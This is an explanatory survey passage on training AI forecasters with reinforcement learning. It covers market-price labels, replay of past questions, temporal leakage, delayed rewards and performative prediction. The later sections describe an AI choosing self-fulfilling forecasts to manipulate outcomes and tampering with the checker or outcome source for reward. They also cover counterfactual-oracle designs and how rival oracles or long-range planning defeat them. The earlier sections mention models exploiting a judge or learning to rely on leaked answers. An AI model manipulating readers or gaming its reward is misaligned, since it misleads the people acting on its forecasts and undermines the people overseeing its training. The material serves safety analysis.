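A trainer can also avoid much of the luck by scoring the forecast against an estimate of the probability instead of the single outcome. Levy tested how much this could help using school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. In one group of runs, Levy rewarded a small model for coming close to the correct answer. In another, Levy treated the answer as a percentage chance, so that an answer of 60 became 100 with a probability of 60% and 0 otherwise, and rewarded the model for coming close to that result.

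The model trained on correct answers got about 75% of the problems exactly right. The model trained on random results got about 65%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs, and a model rewarded only for the format of its answer got 67.5%. Levy concludes that the random results usually did harm, but the evidence is weak because the difference from the format-only model is only one standard deviation. The advantage of training on correct answers rather than random results is much clearer, at four standard deviations.

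Levy then trained models on the 512 most heavily traded yes/no questions on Polymarket, using the current market price as the correct answer. If an event trades at 70 cents, a forecast of *p* earns

0.7 × ln *p* + 0.3 × ln(1 − *p*).

This is the average logarithmic score that the forecast would earn if the event really had a 70% chance. The reward no longer depends on what happens, and the trainer doesn't have to wait for it to happen. (A later market price can also serve as the label, as the next section explains.)

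| Model | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.66 | −0.42 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for comparison | −0.62 | |

Higher scores are better. The trained models beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024, when all of them had the same short news summaries. But the scores measure agreement with the market, which the training also rewarded, so they don't show directly that the trained models became better at predicting events.

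The model must not see the price used as its label, because it could then copy that price. Levy later found the exact price, or a figure close to it, in eight of 1,024 news summaries, too few to explain the results. For the share in the running example, today's price of 100 dollars would be useless as a label because anyone can look it up. A trainer could instead use the prices of options on the share, which imply a probability distribution for its price in June.

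Where no market exists, similar past cases can supply the label. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to forecast at each play of an American football game whether the team with the ball would win. A game has well over a hundred plays but only one result, so there are far fewer outcomes than the number of plays suggests.

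Rewarding the model for the actual result made its calibration worse. The noisy rewards pulled its forecasts towards whichever result had happened, and training also made its reasoning incoherent. This may be because the model learned to justify the result instead of weighing the evidence available beforehand, an effect Xu and colleagues describe for outcome rewards in general.

Singh and colleagues replaced the result with the share of past games that teams in similar situations had won. If 280 of 400 such teams won, for example, the label is 70%, with a standard error of 2.3 points, whereas a single outcome has a standard deviation of 46 points. They also stopped the training from changing the model's reasoning, either by having the model answer without reasoning or by applying the updates only to the final forecast. With the reward based on past games, the model that answered without reasoning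 became as well calibrated as the betting market.

Computing a label from past cases requires deciding how similar those cases must be. If a strict definition leaves only 25 cases, the standard error would be 9 percentage points. A broader definition gives more cases but leaves out differences that matter, such as whether the quarterback is injured.

Another approach is to reward how the model handles evidence as well as the result. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) penalises a model for changing its probability when the evidence doesn't support the change, and can reward each stage of a rollout separately. This gives the model useful feedback even when luck decides the outcome, but it requires a judge to assess the reasoning, and the model may learn to exploit that judge.

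### Whether a steadier label limits the AI

An AI that learns from someone else's probabilities may never learn more than they contain. In the football experiment, for instance, the trained model had the same Brier score as a simple table of past results, and the betting market did slightly better because it used live information from the game. If the label ignores a piece of evidence, the AI loses reward on average by using it. If a trainer labeled the share question with the past returns of similar companies, the AI would learn to ignore news about this company's new product.

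Market prices impose a looser limit, because they already include much of the news. As with measurement error, random errors in the prices average out over many questions, so the model can become more accurate than the individual prices it learned from. Systematic errors don't average out. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were biased in some very important areas.

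Xu and colleagues describe the choice between outcomes and market prices as a tradeoff between variance and bias. Suppose a certain kind of event has a 70% chance of happening, and a market prices it 5 points too high. The average of 84 independent outcomes has a standard error of 5 points, so the average is a more accurate guide than the market price only when it includes more than 84 outcomes.

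For most AI forecasters, learning everything the market price reflects would still be a large improvement. On a scale where always answering 50% earns 50 points, Dominus found that ForecastBench's baseline models earned 51.5 without seeing the market price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have earned 70.9. An AI that forecast as well as a market could also answer questions that no market covers. But it would be little use to a trader, who can profit only where the market is wrong.

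Training directly on outcomes has no such limit, and it has worked for Turtel and colleagues and in *AlphaBet*. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) keeps the AI more independent of the market by training a search agent on outcomes while hiding market prices. The agent can then earn a higher reward only through its research and what it already knows.

Levy's attempt to train on outcomes failed because the models came to answer 50% to every question. Levy first blamed the noise, but according to a note added in October 2026, these results are weaker evidence because the training divided by the spread of the rewards, which can distort forecasts. The damage to the models' reasoning is harder to dismiss, since Turtel and colleagues also had to penalize gibberish.

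The better label therefore depends mostly on how many independent outcomes the trainer has. With a few hundred, a model will usually learn more from market prices or a good set of past cases. With many thousands, training on outcomes can correct the errors in those labels. A trainer could start with market prices and finish with outcomes, so that the model has to learn only what the market missed from the noisy outcomes. That second stage would still need a great deal of data. Turtel and colleagues' best system was still less accurate than the market, so learning from market prices would not yet have limited its accuracy.

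## Waiting for the outcome: three ways to train despite the delay

Training on outcomes requires thousands of them, and a three-month forecast made on 2 March can't be rewarded until 2 June. If a trainer waited for each batch of forecasts to resolve before updating the model and asking for the next batch, 200 updates would take 50 years. If the trainer kept updating the model on other questions in the meantime, the reward in June would be used to update a different model from the one that made the forecast.

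Trainers can deal with the delay in three ways. They can ask the model about past events whose outcomes they already know, store live forecasts and update the model when the outcomes arrive, or reward a forecast before anyone knows the outcome.

### Replaying the past

In December, a trainer can ask the model to forecast the share's closing price on 2 June as if today were 2 March. The program gives the model only information from before 2 March. The program already has the closing price, so it can compute the reward at once.

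Turtel and colleagues trained a model this way in *Future-as-Label*. Their software took news articles up to a cutoff date, wrote a yes/no question about what would happen next, and found the answer in later articles. The 5,120 training questions had forecast dates between July 2024 and January 2025 and resolved within days or weeks, always after the training data of the base model, Qwen3-32B, ended. The reward was the logarithmic score. The tests used 500 later questions of the same kind and 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus:

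| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, own questions | Calibration error, own questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one forecast | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Untrained, median of seven | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Untrained, seven times larger | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

On the Metaculus questions, training improved the Brier score by 27% and halved the calibration error. On the other set, it improved the Brier score by 19%. But the untrained model's logarithmic score on the Metaculus questions was −0.721, worse than the −0.693 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Some of the gain may therefore come from reducing overconfidence rather than from better foresight.

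That model read a fixed set of articles, but the model in *Do Your Own Research* searches the web itself. It trained on 2,113 Polymarket questions that had already been resolved, with forecast dates set 7 to 90 days before the outcome. Three filters check its search results. One blocks prediction-market sites, another removes text dated after the forecast date, and the third is a separate language model that judges whether a result reveals the outcome.

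Training lowered the calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. The model also gave a forecast on nearly every question, up from 79%, and made 2.25 searches per question instead of 3.8. But its Brier score on 265 test questions was 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.250 it would have gotten by always answering 50%. The market's prices scored 0.189. The test was also hard for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0.256 with the same tools.

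The filters may be part of the reason, because they also remove legitimate evidence. In one example, the model had to forecast on 11 June 2026 whether President Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filters rejected two pages it tried to open, and one of its searches returned only an article from August 2024.

A blog post, *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*, describes a replay that gives the model dated versions of its usual tools, such as old Wikipedia revisions and Wayback Machine copies of websites. It reports that models trained on ready-made summaries soon stopped improving, apparently because the summaries lacked the necessary information, while a model that could search kept improving. The main test had only 100 questions.

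### How the future leaks into the past

Replay teaches forecasting only if nothing from after the forecast date reaches the model. Leakage in a test exaggerates the model's skill. Leakage does more damage in training, because a rollout that includes the leaked answer gets the highest reward. The model then learns to rely on leaked answers, which won't exist when it forecasts real future events. Xu and colleagues distinguish leakage through the model's inputs from leakage through its training data.

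Telling a model to ignore what it learned in training doesn't work well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models questions that had resolved before or after their training data ended. The models did much better on the earlier ones. An instruction to use only knowledge from before January 2023 closed 48% of the gap. Reasoning models hardly ever mentioned later events in their reasoning, but their remaining gap was larger than the other models'.

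The later questions could have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that resolved after both cutoffs.

Models also memorize prices. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes an experiment by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which a model often reproduced past economic and financial figures exactly, even when told to respect a cutoff date. *Profit Mirage* (2025) reports that three models showed significant recall when asked about closing prices and market moves from January 2022 to June 2023.

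Even a vague memory of the outcome can distort the results. If it moves a forecast halfway from what the model would otherwise have predicted to the actual outcome, the error halves and the squared error falls by three quarters. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) makes this point and also shows that the usual check, comparing scores before and after the training cutoff, can't prove leakage. Four of five models failed a version of that check on questions whose outcomes they couldn't have memorised. Models legitimately have more relevant information about events close to their cutoff, so their scores decline with time even without leakage. A sudden drop exactly at the cutoff is better evidence, but Zhang and Stadie found no significant drop in five models that looked suspicious under the usual check.

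The safest remedy is to use only forecast dates after the model's training data ends. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the official cutoff isn't always reliable. GPT-4o's was October 2023, but when told it was November, the model described a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. It may have guessed, since the press had already discussed a visit. The paper suggests starting a few months after the official cutoff, or at the model's release date. This leaves the newest models with the fewest questions. For a model released six months ago, three-month forecasts can be checked only if they are dated in the first three of those months.

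Web search can leak the answer even with a date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched Google for pages from before the opening dates of 393 resolved Metaculus questions. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major clue from after that date, and for 41% a page gave the answer outright. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. They found several causes:

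- **Updated pages.** A database of missile launches first appeared in 2017 but had entries up to 2023.
- **Sidebars.** An article from 2016 carried a link to news of a North Korean missile launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page that gave 2020 as its last update mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023.
- **Missing events.** A timeline of US-Iran conflict up to 2025 listed no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

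Search rankings can also leak information about later events, because today's search engine ranks the old pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic.

These leaks can make a mediocre forecaster look excellent. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, recorded search results while prediction-market questions were still open, then repeated the searches after the outcomes, with filters for the original date. They had Gemini 3.8 Flash forecast 60 questions from each set of results:

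| Search results | Questions where the results all but state the outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded before the outcome | 10% | 0.224 |
| Serper, repeated with date filter | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, repeated with date filter | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, repeated with date filter | 92% | 0.080 |

The 10% is mostly false alarms and questions whose answers were already public. For comparison, the market scored 0.176 on the full set of 144 questions.

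Stronger filters help but don't catch everything. In *OracleProto* (2026), 1.37% of 10,000 search results that had passed the filters revealed later facts. If these leaks were spread at random, a model that read 50 results per question would see a leak on about half of all questions. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, so the true share should be lower.

Tao and colleagues record search results in advance, which keeps later information out of them. But the record contains only what their own queries found, so a model trained on it can learn to read evidence but not to search for it. This is a serious limit because, on the forecasts where models trailed the market most, missing public information accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading the evidence.

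Revised figures can leak the future even without search. Enron restated several years of earnings after its accounting scandal, and Paleka and colleagues note that many databases no longer contain the original numbers. Predicting Enron's collapse from the restated earnings doesn't show forecasting skill. Share prices can have the same problem. If the company in the running example splits its shares in May, the price for 2 March will be 50 dollars in an adjusted series but 100 in that day's news articles. The mismatch reveals the coming split, and probably a price rise too, because companies usually split their shares after the price has risen.

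The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A trainer collecting resolved questions in 2025 can include it only because she died, since she would have turned 100 in 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another gave away their answers in this way. Questions written from later news can be worse. Nobody would ask whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit unless one had. On one set of such questions, even weak classifiers reached an accuracy of over 80%. The remedy is to keep only questions that would have been resolved by now whatever the answer, and to write them using only information available at the time of the forecast. A question about a closing price on a fixed date meets the first condition once that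 date has passed.

Finally, the outcome of one training question can leak information about the answer to another. For example, a model that has just learned who won an election has an unfair advantage on an earlier question about the primaries. Training on the questions in date order helps, but Paleka and colleagues object that this teaches only short-range forecasting, because the model has always just learned about the latest events. Practicing three-month forecasts without leaks would require every forecast date to come after all the outcomes used in training so far. The seven months of questions in *Future-as-Label* would then allow only two or three rounds of updates.

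### Training on live forecasts

Forecasting the real future rules out most of these leaks, but the trainer has to wait for the outcomes. *FutureWorld*, described in the first section, keeps the wait to one day by asking only about the next day's events. Han and colleagues trained three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days. Each model learned from about 2,600 questions, not counting those the system discards.

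They then tested the version saved after each day on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved from day to day. The models also did better on the daily test that included multiple-choice and numerical questions, and on some days beat GPT-5.4 with web search. This is good evidence that delayed rewards work, at least when the delay is one day, but weaker evidence of independent forecasting skill, because the models could visit prediction markets and may have learned to look up the odds.

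A longer delay creates *stale rollouts*. The update rule from the first section assumes that the rollouts come from the model it is updating. In *FutureWorld*, each day's forecasts start shortly before the model is updated on the previous day's forecasts, so each batch comes from a model that is one update old. If the forecasts covered three months and the updates stayed daily, each batch would come from a model about 90 updates old.

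The standard correction is to weight each stored rollout by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one. If the old model answered "103 dollars" 10% of the time and the current one does so 30% of the time, each stored answer of 103 counts three times. On average this gives the right update, provided the old model could have produced every answer the current one might give.

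The correction becomes unreliable for long answers, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. If each of 1,000 pieces has become just 1% more likely, the weight is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, and that one rollout dominates the batch. Training algorithms therefore limit the weights, which keeps the updates stable but means their direction is no longer exactly right.

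A trainer could avoid stale rollouts by freezing the model for three months and then making one large update, which allows four updates a year. The trainer could also save the evidence the old model found and, once the outcome arrives, have the current model forecast from it. The rollouts would then be fresh, and the evidence would contain no later facts. But the current model has trained on other outcomes from those three months, which may hint at the answer. It also gets no practice at searching.

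Training only on the questions that have resolved so far shortens the wait but uses a biased sample. Suppose the trainer asks whether each of 100 shares like the one in the example will touch 130 dollars by 2 June. If volatility stays constant, about 19 will. By mid-April, about 6 already have, so those 6 questions have resolved, all as "yes". A model trained on them learns to predict "yes", although the right forecast on 2 March was 19%. The trainer can avoid this bias by waiting until all the questions from the same forecast date have reached their deadline.

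### Rewarding a forecast before the outcome

A program could also score the March forecast against the price a week later, on 9 March. If price changes are unpredictable on average, the expected price on both 9 March and 2 June is the price on the day of the forecast. If the 13 weekly changes are also unrelated and equally variable, their variances add up, so the first week's variance is a thirteenth of the total. For the share in the example, the standard deviation falls from about 20.6 dollars over 13 weeks to 5.6 over one week.

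If this were the whole story, the best forecast would always be today's price and the AI would have nothing to learn. It is useful only if it knows something that the market doesn't. Suppose it correctly expects an average price of 102 dollars in June while the share trades at 100. How well next week's price rewards this knowledge depends on how quickly the market learns the same thing:

| Price used for the reward | Average rise by then | Standard deviation | Forecasts needed for a gap of two standard errors |
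|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | 2.00 dollars | 20.6 dollars | About 400 |
| 9 March, if the market learns everything in a week | 2.00 dollars | 5.6 dollars | About 30 |
| 9 March, if the market learns at a steady rate | 0.15 dollars | 5.6 dollars | About 5,300 |
| 9 March, if the market learns nothing in a week | 0 | 5.6 dollars | No number is enough |

If information reaches the market at a steady rate, the trainer needs 13 times as many forecasts. But a quarter also contains 13 separate weeks, so the total time needed is about the same. The main drawback, shown in the last row, is that the reward ignores information that takes more than a week to affect the price, which may be what makes a three-month forecaster useful. The reward can also reinforce mistakes. If a rumour lifts the price for two weeks and then fades, the AI learns to raise its June forecast because of the rumour.

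This method also works only for the mean. An AI whose 90% interval for June was scored against the price on 9 March would learn to report about 91 to 110 dollars instead of 72 to 139.

For a yes/no event, the later price of a prediction-market contract can replace the outcome as the training label. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found in a simple simulation that this label sometimes worked better than both the final outcome and the market price on the forecast date, particularly with a moderate number of similar events. The later price reflects some news that arrived after the forecast, but it is less noisy than a yes or no. In practice, the blog post on replay reports that training on market prices was steadier than training on outcomes but carried over poorly to less-discussed questions.

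Where no market exists, Lee and colleagues suggest using the model's own later forecast as the label, made with the news that has come out since. Its forecast from the same day would be useless because it contains no new information.

Scoring a forecast against a later forecast is the idea behind *temporal-difference learning*, which Richard Sutton described in 1988. The basic rule is

new value = old forecast + step size × (next forecast − old forecast).

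Suppose the model forecasts 103 dollars on 2 March and 105 dollars on 9 March. With a step size of 0.1, the rule moves the forecast for 2 March to 103.2. Each later forecast moves towards the one after it in the same way, and the last one moves towards the actual closing price. A setting called λ (lambda) controls how much weight the later values get, from 0, where only the next forecast counts, to 1, where only the outcome counts. With 13 weekly steps and a λ of 0.9, the outcome gets 0.9^12, or 28%, of the weight in the first forecast's target.

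The weakness is that forecasts can agree with one another and still be wrong. A model that forecasts 150 dollars every week receives no correction until the share closes at 108. Even then, with a λ of 0, the first pass over the data corrects only the last forecast, and each further pass carries the correction back one more week. A language model could also earn a perfect interim reward by never changing its forecast. A trainer can reduce this risk by taking the later forecasts from a separate, frozen copy of the model and by continuing to train on real outcomes as well.

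### Outcomes that come too late or never

No practical training run can reward a forecast of the sea level in 2100 by checking it against the outcome. The only new information that arrives in time is what other forecasters think. In *reciprocal scoring*, which Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues proposed in 2021, two groups of skilled forecasters work separately, and each person tries to predict the other group's median forecast. If the other group is careful and well informed, a forecaster's best guess at that median is often their own careful forecast of the outcome.

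Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen proposed a *self-resolving prediction market* in 2023. Forecasters report one after another, and each sees all the earlier reports. After each report, there is some chance that the market closes. The program then scores all but the last few forecasters against the final report instead of the outcome.

In such a market, the AI does best by forecasting honestly if the final forecaster is honest and knows everything the AI knows and more. Suppose the AI expects the sea to rise by 60 centimetres. The final forecast may be higher or lower, but the AI must expect it to average 60. If the AI expected it to average 65, it would already have reason to forecast 65 itself. The AI minimises its expected squared error against the final forecast by reporting the average it expects, which is 60. For the same reason, trainers can score the AI against an informed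 market price from a week later instead of the outcome.

The argument fails if the others don't learn what the AI knows. Suppose the AI finds a mistake in a famous study of ice sheets and raises its forecast to 75 centimetres. If the other group misses the mistake and forecasts 60, reciprocal scoring rewards the AI for forecasting 60 too. A self-resolving market does better if later forecasters can work out from the AI's report that it has found something.

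Honesty is also not the only stable strategy. If every forecaster expects the others to say 50 centimetres, each does best by saying 50, and they all earn a perfect score without doing any research.

For AI systems, the greatest danger is that they will agree on the same error. Two copies of one model were trained on the same texts and may both forecast 60 for the same bad reason. Training them to predict each other's answers brings those answers closer together, which raises the reward even if accuracy doesn't improve. Using models from different developers and giving them different evidence should help, but different models often make the same mistakes, as Kota found when several of them resolved the same questions.

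A trainer can test the method on questions that resolve within weeks by training one copy of a model on agreement and another on outcomes, then comparing their accuracy. If the copy trained on agreement does nearly as well, that is some reason to trust the method on questions that take longer to resolve. But the test would not reveal a shared error about a slow process like melting ice sheets, because a few weeks of outcomes contain almost no information about that process.

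## When the forecast changes the outcome

So far, the AI's forecast on 2 March has had no effect on the share's price on 2 June. That changes if people read the forecast and act on it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast can also make itself wrong, as when a warning of a traffic jam keeps drivers away. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys research on both effects.

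The theory of scoring usually assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person asking can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy stated this assumption openly in his 1956 paper on the subject.

For training, the worry is that the reward may favour a forecast because of what it does to the outcome. The argument has four premises:

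1. The closer the forecast comes to the outcome, the larger the reward.
2. People read the forecast before the outcome occurs.
3. Their reactions change the outcome.
4. Some forecasts make the outcome easier to predict.

If all four are true, such a forecast can earn more than the AI's honest estimate, and training can push the model towards it.

Every method described so far rewards a forecast for being close to the outcome. A forecast can change that outcome if someone reads it in time to act on it. This can't happen when a trainer replays past questions, because the outcome was settled before the model answered. If a company sells its AI's forecasts and later trains the AI on how they turned out, though, customers may act on a forecast before the outcome is settled.

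How much readers' reactions change the outcome depends on how many readers there are and how much they trust the AI. Fifty subscribers will hardly move the share price of a large company, but *underspecification of oracle ai* warns that the readers of a highly trusted AI could. A good record attracts readers, so the problem should grow as forecasts improve.

### A forecast of zero

A forecast can make the outcome easier to predict. In Stuart Armstrong's example, the forecast is that a company's share price will be zero. Investors and customers read it, lose confidence and drive the company into bankruptcy, which makes the forecast exactly right.

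Forecasting zero is a bad gamble unless that forecast is extremely likely to make the company collapse. Suppose that a forecast of 100 dollars has no effect on the price, which follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. That forecast has an average squared error of 20² = 400. A forecast of zero has no error if the company collapses, but an average squared error of 100² + 20² = 10,400 if it survives. Zero is therefore better only if the chance of survival is below 400/10,400, or about 3.8%, which means the forecast would have to cause a collapse with a probability above about 96%.

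Few companies would fail so reliably because of one forecast, though a bank that depends on its depositors' confidence might come closer. But the threshold depends on the reward:

| Reward | Average for a forecast of 100 | Average for zero if the company survives | Chance of collapse that makes zero better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus squared error | −400 | −10,400 | Above 96% |
| Minus absolute error | −16 | −100 | Above 84% |
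| Falls from 1 to 0 at a miss of 20 dollars | 0.37 | 0 | Above 37% |
| 1 for a miss of up to 2 dollars, otherwise 0 | 0.08 | 0 | Above 8% |

The bounded rewards that trainers often prefer give much weaker protection, because they limit the penalty for a failed gamble.

An AI can also gain without destroying a company. Suppose a forecast of 90 dollars persuades the company to cancel a risky project, which leaves the average price at 100 dollars but cuts the standard deviation to 15. The average squared error is then 10² + 15² = 325, which is lower than 400 even though the forecast is 10 dollars too low.

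If the forecast influences the price more weakly, the gain from shifting it may be too small to affect training. Suppose raising or lowering a $100 forecast by a dollar moves the average price 30 cents in the same direction, and the standard deviation is always 20% of the average price. Errors in dollars shrink as the price falls, so a forecast of $97.60 has a lower average squared error than one of $100, but only 397 instead of 400. Detecting that difference would take about 300,000 published forecasts at each value. Scoring the logarithm of the price would remove this incentive, because the spread of the logarithm stays the same when the average price changes.

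### Would a trained model do this?

Training on past questions removes the direct incentive to influence outcomes, since they have already happened. The same is true of live questions if nobody sees the forecasts before the questions resolve, as a commenter argues in *Can’t we avoid this just by being careful about credit assignment?* The reply there is that a sufficiently capable model could work out that self-fulfilling forecasts exist, even if its training included none.

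Suppose one model reports the average price it expects, while another searches for the number that will turn out to have the smallest error. On past questions both answer 102.0 dollars, so they earn the same reward and training doesn't favor either one. They differ only once people read their forecasts, when the second model might choose a number for its effect on readers.

Training won't necessarily produce the second model. A commenter on Armstrong's *Contest*, a 2019 blog post that offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, objects to arguing from what would earn the most reward, and says the argument should show that training would find a model with the property in question. A model that has never seen a forecast affect an outcome has never succeeded with the tactic, and reporting what it expects may be easier to learn.

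Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways the behaviour could still arise:

- The model chooses its answer by searching for the one with the highest expected score.
- Some pressure other than ordinary training, such as competition between companies, selects the models that survive.
- A model that learned from historical data carries its habits over to a setting where it has influence.
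- Developers create powerful models by a method that doesn't use gradient updates.

If an investment firm runs 20 competing models and keeps the one with the best record, it may keep the one whose forecasts happen to move prices, even if no model was scheming to do so.

No study of language-model forecasters in the earlier sections reports a model steering an outcome, and most of those models trained on events they couldn't affect. The reasons to expect a model to steer outcomes currently come from arguments and toy experiments. But past data goes out of date, so a trainer will eventually want to train on new outcomes, and by then people may be acting on the model's forecasts.

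### Hiding some of the forecasts

The design by Armstrong and O'Rourke from the first section, which they call the *counterfactual oracle*, scores forecasts against new outcomes that the forecasts haven't influenced. After the AI gives its forecast, a random draw decides whether anyone sees it. With a small probability, say 1%, the system hides the forecast from everyone and later rewards the AI according to how close the forecast was to the outcome. Otherwise, people read the forecast and the AI gets no reward.

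If E stands for the event that the system hides the forecast, the expected reward is

(probability of E) × (average of S(*F*, *o*) when E happens),

where S is a score that is consistent for the mean, such as minus the squared error. The AI can't change the probability of E. And when E happens, nobody has read *o*, so the outcome *F* can't depend on it. The AI therefore faces an ordinary forecasting problem, and its best report is the mean of *F* given E, the expected price if nobody reads the forecast. A forecast of zero can't bankrupt a company that never hears of it, and if people do hear of it, the AI earns nothing from the bankruptcy.

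The random draw that decides which answers count has to come after the model answers. Paul Christiano makes this point about a closely related method in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. If the model can't predict which answers will count, those answers are a fair sample of all its answers, and it can't behave well only when it is being scored. The blog post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* adds that the model keeps learning as the world changes, which it couldn't do by replaying a fixed set of old questions.

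Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies, whose profits would be 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 25 if nobody read the forecast. If people do read it, the profit becomes

0.7 × (unread profit) + 0.6 × (forecast).

A company would make a profit of 6 if nobody read the forecast. If the forecast is published, the profit becomes 4.2 plus 0.6 times the forecast. Publishing a forecast of 6 therefore raises the profit to 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 would come true, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

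A small neural network trained only on the hidden cases learned to forecast them with zero error, so it forecast 6 for this company. Its error in the published cases stayed above zero because a perfect forecast of the unread profit is always too low there by 30% of that profit, which gives an average squared error of about 19 across the 26 companies.

The experiment confirms that the design teaches the network the unread value. It provides little evidence about safety, because a small network that learns only one number per company can't plan or discover a manipulative answer. The claim that the design would restrain a highly capable AI depends on the argument about incentives.

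### Costs of the design, and ways around it

The model learns from very few cases. If it takes 1,600 independent forecasts to detect a small degree of skill, and only 1% of forecasts are hidden, the model has to make 160,000 forecasts to produce enough hidden ones. A trainer could hide a fifth of the forecasts instead, but readers would lose access to them. It would be more efficient to train on past questions first and use the hidden cases to keep the model up to date.

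Giving published forecasts a reward of zero can also add a lot of noise to training. If the other forecasts are scored by minus the squared error, zero is the highest possible reward, so an algorithm that compares rewards across questions would treat every published forecast as perfect. The effect averages out because the draw doesn't depend on the answer, but skipping the update for published forecasts avoids the noise.

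Another drawback is that the forecast describes what would happen if nobody read it. In Armstrong's words, it is "about another world, that we don't inhabit". Sometimes the reader wants this. For example, a government deciding whether to order an evacuation needs to know how many people a flood would harm without one. But an investor who relies on a forecast that the company will earn 6 will be wrong when it earns 7.8.

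*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) suggests asking for two forecasts, one that assumes nobody will read it and one without that assumption. The difference between them, here 10.5 − 6 = 4.5, shows how much publishing the forecast could change the outcome. The forecast for the published case is self-fulfilling, so it is safer to use it as a warning than as a forecast to act on.

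The design also fails if people read a similar forecast from somewhere else. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after hiding the first one's answer, because the first might anticipate this and forecast what will happen once people read the second one's answer. A commenter on the blog post points out that this can also happen by accident when several companies each build their own oracle. Suppose two companies' AIs forecast the same profit, each system independently hides 1% of its forecasts, and publishing either forecast has the effect described above. When one forecast is hidden, the other is public 99% of the time. Both AIs then learn to forecast about 10.4, almost the same as if they had trained on published forecasts. Using a single random draw to decide whether to hide both forecasts would solve this, but the rival companies would have to agree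 to it.

The argument also assumes that the AI cares only about its score on the current question. Otherwise, it could use a published forecast to calm the market and make next quarter's hidden question easier. Commenters on the blog post broadly agreed that common training algorithms reward performance on one question at a time. Methods that keep or discard whole models according to their long-run record can favour models that plan across questions. One commenter thought that even ordinary training might produce a model that plans further ahead, if such models are simpler or easier to find.

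Even if a forecast is hidden from people, an AI that could alter the program that checks it, or the source of the realised value, could earn a high reward without forecasting well. To prevent this, the blog post recommends obtaining the outcome independently and keeping the comparison as simple as possible. A critic replied that the checker is still a physical system, so making it hard to attack is as difficult as confining the AI.

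For today's forecasters, the risk depends mainly on what the model can access. A model that only returns a number has few ways to interfere, but one that can post online or edit a public database has more, especially if the source used to check the forecast is an obscure web page rather than a stock exchange. A trainer can reduce the risk by giving the model read-only tools, keeping the outcome records out of its reach and comparing several sources.

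Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe an alternative in which people see every forecast, but the AI must choose from a short list of answers that people have judged safe. For the share price, the list could run from 80 to 130 dollars in steps of 10. The AI couldn't forecast zero, but it could still pick the listed price that readers were most likely to make true. This method works best for questions whose best answer stays the same after people have read it.

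### Forecasts that stay true once published

Perdomo and colleagues analysed the common practice of publishing every forecast and retraining on the results. They call a model *performatively stable* if retraining it on the outcomes that follow its own forecasts would leave it unchanged. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest average error when each model is scored on the outcomes that follow its own forecasts.

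For the company with an unread profit of 6, retraining leads to the stable forecast of 10.5. The first forecast of 6 produces a profit of 7.8, which becomes the next forecast. That produces 8.9, then 9.5, and so on, with each round closing 40% of the remaining gap. If each unit of forecast raised the profit by more than one unit, the forecasts would grow without limit. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles if the error measure is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough, and the outcomes don't react too strongly to changes in the model. Without these conditions, it may never settle. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) addresses strong reactions, for which an earlier method finds a stable random mixture of models but must release very many models to find it.

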